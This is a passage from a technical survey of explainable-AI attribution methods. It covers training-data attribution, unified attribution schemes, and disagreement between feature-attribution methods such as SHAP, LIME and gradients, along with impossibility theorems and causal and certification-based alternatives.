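Fine-tuning is also an easier case than training a language model from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The training problems required multiplying and then adding, and the models were tested on adding and then multiplying. When MAGIC worked backwards through all 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter model, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. That compounds to a factor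 of more than 50 digits, too large for the usual number formats, and nearly half the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

Limiting the gradient's size made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Neither result differs significantly from chance, although 12 subsets per run are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Attribution over 100 training steps scored 0.86 to 0.99 at four stages of the larger model's training. So these methods can reliably show what a model learned from a short stretch of data, but not yet which documents in its whole training set explain an output.

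Even the accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had almost no correlation with the old one (at most 0.09). Patterns for whole kinds of data did carry over between runs, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

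Scores for individual training examples can also fail to show the effect of removing a whole group. When Lee and colleagues continued training without any worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Yet the average score of individual worked examples was close to zero, because the helpful and harmful ones roughly cancelled out, so adding up the scores would have suggested that worked examples hardly mattered. Part of the effect of removing them may come from format, since they were laid out like the test problems.

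*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a simple case in which no additive scores can work. The output is 1 if the training data include group 1 or 2 (or both) and also group 3 or 4 (or both), and 0 otherwise. Shapley values would give each group 0.25, which predicts 0.5 both for groups 1 and 2 together and for groups 1 and 3 together. The true outputs are 0 and 1, respectively. The paper proposes a non-linear formula that predicts the result for a whole subset. On a task with 12 groups, this raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.16, which is still poor.

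All these checks used small models. The largest, Gemma-2B, has about 2 billion parameters. Researchers have computed approximate influence functions for a model with 52 billion parameters, but checking the resulting scores would mean retraining that model hundreds of times, which is too expensive.

### One scheme for three kinds of score

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature attribution, training-data attribution and component attribution are much more alike than their separate literatures suggest. All three use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. They differ mainly in whether they score input features, training examples or model components.

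The clearest row of their table contains methods based on Shapley values. The last two columns below are not part of their table.

| Method | What receives the score | What it means to leave something out | Work needed for each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Input features | Replace the feature's value | Run the model on altered inputs |
| Data Shapley | Training examples | Train without the example | Train a new model |
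| Neuron Shapley | Neurons | Disable the neuron | Run an altered model |

All three methods average over possible orders, so a better way to sample orders could improve each one. Other rows show similar parallels. LIME, datamodels and COAR fit a linear formula to the effects of removing features, training examples and components, respectively. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and TracIn does so along the path of training.

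Zhang and colleagues also use the table to find gaps. For example, researchers have used several alternatives to the Shapley value for feature attribution, but the table lists none for component attribution. This seems a sensible way to look for new methods, and it might have prevented some of the duplicated work that Saphra and Wiegreffe described.

Two researchers can use the same formula and still measure different things, because the formula doesn't determine what it means to leave something out. The dispute between interventional and observational SHAP scores was over what it means to leave out a feature. Data Shapley requires a similar choice between repeating one training run and averaging over many. Leaving out a neuron can mean setting its activation to zero, to an average or to its value on another input.

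Evidence about one kind of attribution score is weak evidence about another. A training set with 1% of its examples missing is still a normal training set, so retraining on it clearly shows the effect of removing them, but takes a lot of compute. Blacking out part of a photograph takes almost no compute, but the network may react to the black squares. A good linear datamodeling score (LDS) for a training-data method therefore does little to support a similar method for image regions.

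The "gradient" category is the loosest of the three. Feature methods take the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Training-data methods compare the gradients of two losses with respect to the parameters, and component methods use gradients with respect to internal activations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these calculations have different purposes.

Zhang and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including the view that feature, training-data and component attribution have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so. On this view, feature attributions are naturally compared with interpretable models, training-data methods with other ways of selecting data, and component methods with techniques for removing unneeded parts of a network. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this but think unification can still suggest new research. The two positions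 are compatible, because researchers can borrow a sampling technique from another field without adopting that field's goals.

A second objection is that other classifications may be more useful. For example, sorting methods into model-agnostic and model-specific helps people choose a feature attribution method. Zhang and colleagues reply that this distinction doesn't extend to component attribution, because every component method is model-specific. That is a good reason not to base a general scheme on it, but an auditor without access to the model's internals still needs to know which methods they can run.

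Critics can also object that some methods don't fit the three techniques. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders and some simulation-based methods for training data don't fit, but say their categories cover most representative methods. Sparse autoencoders are a substantial exception because so much recent work uses them. The exception makes sense, since an autoencoder has to find the features inside a model before anyone can score them.

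Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that communities give the same words different meanings for historical and cultural reasons. Zhang and colleagues regard this argument as consistent with their own position. That is fair for techniques, but communities can share a table of techniques and still mean different things by "mechanistic" or "feature".

The scheme is most useful as a reminder that one output, such as a refused loan, can have three different kinds of explanation, which don't conflict and can't replace one another.

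### Two meanings of "attribution" in language models

For language models, "attributing an answer to a source" can mean two things. In NLP research, it usually means finding a document that supports the answer, as a citation does. In research on training data, it means finding a document that caused the model to give the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind corroborative and the second contributive. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) draws the same distinction.

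Suppose someone asks for the diameter of the moon and the model answers "3,475 kilometers". A source corroborates the answer if it contains the same words, paraphrases them or logically implies them. The source can be any document, including one published after the model was trained, and it would equally support the same answer from a different model.

A contributive source must be in the training data, and the test is what would happen if the model had trained without it. Most methods measure the change in loss, but Worledge and colleagues point out that loss does not measure meaning, and suggest comparing the answers themselves. Suppose the original answer was "3,475 kilometers". If the retrained model outputs "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the new answer does not imply the original. If it outputs "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, even if the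 loss changed a lot.

An astronomy page can corroborate the answer even if the model was not trained on it, and a training document about something else can influence the answer without corroborating it. Some documents do both. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a training document that matches the output exactly and also strongly influenced it may be a sign of memorisation.

The distinction matters most when the answer is wrong. Checking the answer against reliable documents can expose the error but doesn't show why the model made it. A contributive method might identify the training documents responsible, but it may also flag documents with no relevant content, so a developer still has to check which ones contain the false claim. Lawyers may need both kinds of attribution, one to confirm that a generated document follows local law and the other to find out whose text it borrows from.

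Systems that search the web before answering place retrieved passages in the model's input, so a cited passage may have caused the answer without being in the training data. Feature attribution can test whether it did, for example by removing the passage and running the model again. A citation alone doesn't show that the passage caused the answer, since the model could have given the same answer without it.

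## Why methods disagree, and attempts to unify them

Two explanation methods can disagree even when the software has computed both correctly. Take the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which is the bright spot from the section on gradients, in another notation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, while occlusion, which replaces x with 0, gives x a score of 1.

The zero gradient correctly shows that making the spot slightly brighter would not change the output, but it is misleading about what would happen if the spot went dark. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, while occlusion measures the effect of removing the spot. Heatmaps show both as colour, so a reader can't tell from the picture which one was measured.

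### How much methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, and instead checked whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. The sample came from the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so it provides little evidence about people who use these methods occasionally.

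Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those that match in both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order.

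They compared LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on six types of model. Four made predictions from tables, one covering 4,937 criminal defendants and another covering 1,000 German loan applicants. A recurrent network sorted news stories by topic, and ResNet-18 classified photographs.

For a neural network trained on the defendants, most of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some cases. On the news stories, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on regions of photographs, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

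Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. For the defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average about 0.71. Rank agreement, by contrast, can be very low even when two rankings are similar. If two methods order the words identically except that one adds an extra word at the top, every shared word moves down one place and rank agreement is zero. Pixel correlation is also strict, since two maps that outline the same ear a pixel apart can score badly.

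The pattern of disagreement is more informative than its amount. On the tables, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because these methods can conflict on the simplest model there is. Suppose a lender's risk score is

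3 × missed payments + 1 × recent loan applications

and an applicant has one missed payment and six recent applications. The gradient gives scores of 3 and 1, so missed payments come first. Gradient times input gives 3 and 6, so loan applications come first. Another missed payment would raise the risk score more than another application would, but the applications account for more of the present total.

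The experiments from 2025 and 2026 in earlier sections are consistent with this. In the study by You and colleagues, two forms of relevance propagation differed in how well they matched leave-one-out. In the HiLRP comparison, Grad-CAM agreed moderately with Shapley values on one network and hardly at all on another.

Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 data scientists pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. The participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in 7%. The three most common kinds of reason did not depend on what the model computed for that defendant. A third of all reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, and about a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

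Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a metric such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure, but that is 12 of these 14 people.

### Eight methods as one kind of approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They show that eight popular methods all replace the model f with a linear formula g near the input x, and report g's weights as the scores. Each method uses the g that minimises

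average over ξ of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)

where ξ is a random alteration of the input and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the altered input. The methods differ in the alterations they consider, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in whether g has to match the model's output or its slope.

SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. That average is the single slope with the smallest mean squared distance from the gradients. Since a linear formula has the same slope everywhere, SmoothGrad gives the slope of the linear formula that best fits the gradients by this measure.

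The table lists all eight methods. The last column, which is not from Han and colleagues, gives each method's score for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, using noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a replacement value of 0. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to features instead of removing them.

| Method | How the input changes | What g has to match | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slope | 0 |
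| SmoothGrad | Noise | Slope | 0.16 |
| C-LIME | Noise | Output | 0.16 |
| Gradient times input | The whole input shrinks by a vanishingly small fraction | Slope | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input shrinks towards zero by a random fraction | Slope | 1 |
| LIME | Random sets of features disappear, with more weight on small sets | Output | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features disappear, with Shapley weights | Output | 1 |
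| Occlusion | One feature disappears at a time | Output | 1 |

The 0.16 comes from the noise, which at this level takes x below 1, where the slope is 1, about 16% of the time. With less noise, the score would be closer to 0. All eight scores are correct for their own neighbourhood and loss.

Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation is best for all neighbourhoods. Take the linear formula whose largest error over all possible inputs is smallest, and call that error d. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another, because every linear formula is wrong by at least d at some input and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. In the example, the constant formula g = 1 fits f perfectly wherever x is at least 1, but is wrong by 1 at x = 0. The theorem is trivial when the model is itself linear, because d is then zero.

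This is a modest result, since the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may not matter to anyone. Their experiment on faithfulness tests has more practical importance. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, altering these should barely change the output. The five methods that shrink or remove features did best when they set the features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added noise. The choice of test therefore partly determines which method does best, as Klein and colleagues' results for occlusion also suggested.

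Han and colleagues propose choosing a method whose explanation recovers the model when the model is linear. On the lender's formula, the gradient recovers the weights of 3 and 1, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns 3 and 6. For continuous data, they therefore recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or a version of Integrated Gradients that does not multiply by the input.

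That rule is hard to accept for every purpose. The scores of 3 and 6 correctly measure how much this applicant's record added to the risk, compared with an empty record. A refused applicant might want those numbers, while someone deciding which habit to change might want the weights. The rule favours one of these uses without a reason to ignore the other.

The framework also leaves out Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, so it can't explain many of the conflicts in earlier sections. Zhang and colleagues adopt it for the feature-attribution part of their three-way scheme. HiLRP's four operation types instead unify the rules for passing relevance through different networks.

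*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem: Explanation Consensus as a Training Objective* (2023) proposes changing the model instead, by rewarding it during training when explanation methods agree. This could spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still misrepresent the model in the same way. Even for the lender's formula, which is already as simple as a model can be, the gradient and gradient times input rank the features differently.

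### What an attribution score cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive score does not reliably mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not reliably mean that changing it would do nothing. People often make both inferences. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that concluded, from Shapley values near zero, that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

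Methods in this class are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Two invented models, each with a single feature x, show the problem. The input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0. Model A outputs x/2 everywhere. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 0.5 for every further unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 2 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Scores can also differ between models that behave identically near the input. If a third model matches A near 2 but outputs −5 at the baseline, x gets a score of 6.

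Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible under two conditions.

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. One training example outside that range is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to match either behaviour inside the range and bend as required outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

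Suppose a user wants to tell from the score whether a model's output is rising or falling near the input. Under these conditions, any rule for doing so has a worst-case rate of correct detections no higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, so the user could do as well by tossing a coin. This failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about, whereas Han and colleagues' theorem shows only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood.

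The theorem concerns the worst possible model, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They tested whether they could tell from a feature's score which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images.

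These results are better evidence about how people use SHAP than about whether its scores are correct. The tests in the main results moved one feature by up to 10% of its range, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be much further away. On images the feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel seldom matters much. The scores could still be accurate about the comparison with the baseline. But many users want to know what a nearby change would do, and the experiments give them reason to be cautious about using the scores for that.

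The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably distinguishes a sensitive model from an insensitive one, because it measures sensitivity to such changes. The theorem also does not apply to methods that aren't complete, such as Grad-CAM, but that is not evidence that they work.

The most useful way around the problem is to run the model on the changed inputs instead of inferring its behaviour from a score. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, testing five random changes would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features changed together would take about 20,000 changes.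 The approach therefore works well for a loan applicant testing one plan, but not for a search over every pixel in an image.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a 2025 paper that uses learning theory, reaches a similar conclusion for other complex models, including random forests. An auditor learns nothing about such a model from a single local explanation unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. An auditor could therefore also ask for the size of the region in which the explanation holds. The paper leaves open whether richer explanations of this kind would be good enough for regulation.

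*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry nearly the same information. Suppose a bank trains its model twice, and the first version relies on income while the second relies on a closely correlated measure of savings. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one version and savings first for the other, so no ranking that orders the two features can be both faithful and stable across versions. The bank could avoid the contradiction by reporting the features as tied, but the report wouldn't show which one the deployed version relies on. The argument doesn't apply to an auditor who needs an explanation of only that version.

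Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define the task precisely before choosing a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues call for starting with definitions for similar reasons, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a common shortcut fails.

### A common record for every explanation

Three papers from 2026 propose broader remedies, and a simple case helps to compare them. Suppose a network labels a photograph "horse", and occlusion highlights a copyright watermark in the corner while SmoothGrad highlights the horse. Both maps may be correct if the output has levelled off with respect to the watermark, as f did at x = 2, so that removing the watermark changes the output but altering it slightly does not.

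*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) proposes a common way to record how people produce explanations. Existing classifications give a method labels such as "post hoc" or "model-agnostic", but a procedure that uses SHAP scores to search for a counterfactual can carry several labels, and the labels don't record the order of its steps. Zhong's framework describes every explanation as a set of operations in five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, an optional post hoc analysis, and combining the results. The record also lists the sources, assumptions and limitations for each claim.

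The framework separates the analyst, who interprets the evidence and gives an account of it, from the recipient, who interprets that account with different background knowledge. The recipient may therefore misunderstand an accurate account, as lay readers did with the drawings of decision trees.

Zhong applies the framework to seven families of method, from feature attribution to explanations written by language models, and tests it on three difficult cases. This shows that the framework can describe many methods, but Zhong says that describing an explanation this way doesn't establish that it is faithful or that anyone understood it. A framework that can describe every explanation can't reject any, which limits its use in disputes over quality. Zhong did the coding alone, so we don't yet know whether two analysts would produce the same record for the same method.

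A careful record of the horse example would include which class each map explained, what replaced the hidden regions, and how much noise SmoothGrad used. That could quickly settle the dispute if one map explained "horse" and the other "cow". If both explained the same output, the record would show why the maps differ but not which one to use.

### A causal model as the missing standard

Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that explanations do have a correct answer to be compared with, contrary to the common view. He says this answer is the true causal model of the system, which is hard to obtain. A causal model lists the variables, gives an equation for how each one depends on its causes, and assigns probabilities to the outside influences. Anyone who had the true model could calculate what would happen if they changed a variable, or what would have happened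 in a particular case if a variable had been different.

Karimi sorts the questions people ask into six types. Two are about the data (how they are distributed, and what generates them), two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two are about a decision (why the model made it, and why it might have been different). He proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six, if it has no causal loops, no unmeasured common causes, and well-defined outside influences.

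The proof depends heavily on Karimi's definition, which counts an answer as accurate and complete if it matches what the true causal model predicts. Under that definition, it is hardly surprising that someone with the true causal model can give such answers. A critic who thinks a good explanation must also be short or suit its audience would reject the definition, and so would not be persuaded by the theorem.

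An exact causal model also doesn't settle disputes over heatmaps. Developers already have one for their own network, since its code and parameters determine every intermediate value. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has no hidden parts, yet the gradient and occlusion give x different scores. Karimi recognises part of this problem. He counts work on internal mechanisms as successful causal discovery, but says people can't follow billions of low-level variables and need them grouped into meaningful ones. Someone still has to choose how to group the variables and which change to the input to consider.

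Thinking in causal terms would still help with the horse example, because it turns each heatmap into a claim about an intervention that an engineer can carry out. If erasing the watermark lowers the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a cow raises that photograph's "horse" score, the network responds to the watermark. SmoothGrad's map could still be right, because the network may also respond to the horse. The engineer learns which claims are true but still has to decide which of them matters.

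A causal model of the outside world matters more for the refused loan, because the bank's code does not describe how an applicant's income, debt and address affect one another.

### Giving up on explaining black boxes

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Karimi and colleagues say they think the field has chosen the wrong aim. They reject using post hoc explanations of complex models to win users' trust, but they accept that the same tools can help developers find faults.

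Besides the argument about stand-in models, they cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021. Most of these gave shallow explanations, and few let users explore the system and adjust their understanding by interacting with it, which Hoffman found the most helpful approach. The review is reasonable evidence that the systems of that period served users badly, but weaker evidence that nobody can build better ones, particularly because it ends before chat-based language models became common.

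Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing trust based on explanations with reliance based on tested performance. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it for a particular use. A hospital could then rely on a diagnostic system as it does on a drug whose mechanism is only partly known, provided the trials were good. Afroogh and colleagues also want firmer scientific foundations for AI, systems that adapt to particular groups of users, and technical study of models without claims that it explains the world.

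Certification can miss faults that nobody thought to test for. If the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, the horse classifier would pass, because the watermark would predict horses there too. An expert who suspected the watermark could add photographs without it, but may need a heatmap to suspect it in the first place. Certification also doesn't give a refused applicant the reasons that US law requires. The bank could meet that requirement with an interpretable model, which Afroogh and colleagues exempt from their criticism, but not with evidence that its black box is usually right.

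Their proposal would change who deals with the two heatmaps more than it would resolve the conflict between them. A user would see neither map and would rely on the classifier only for uses that experts had certified. The engineer responsible for it would still have both maps, and would still need to find out how the classifier behaves without the watermark.
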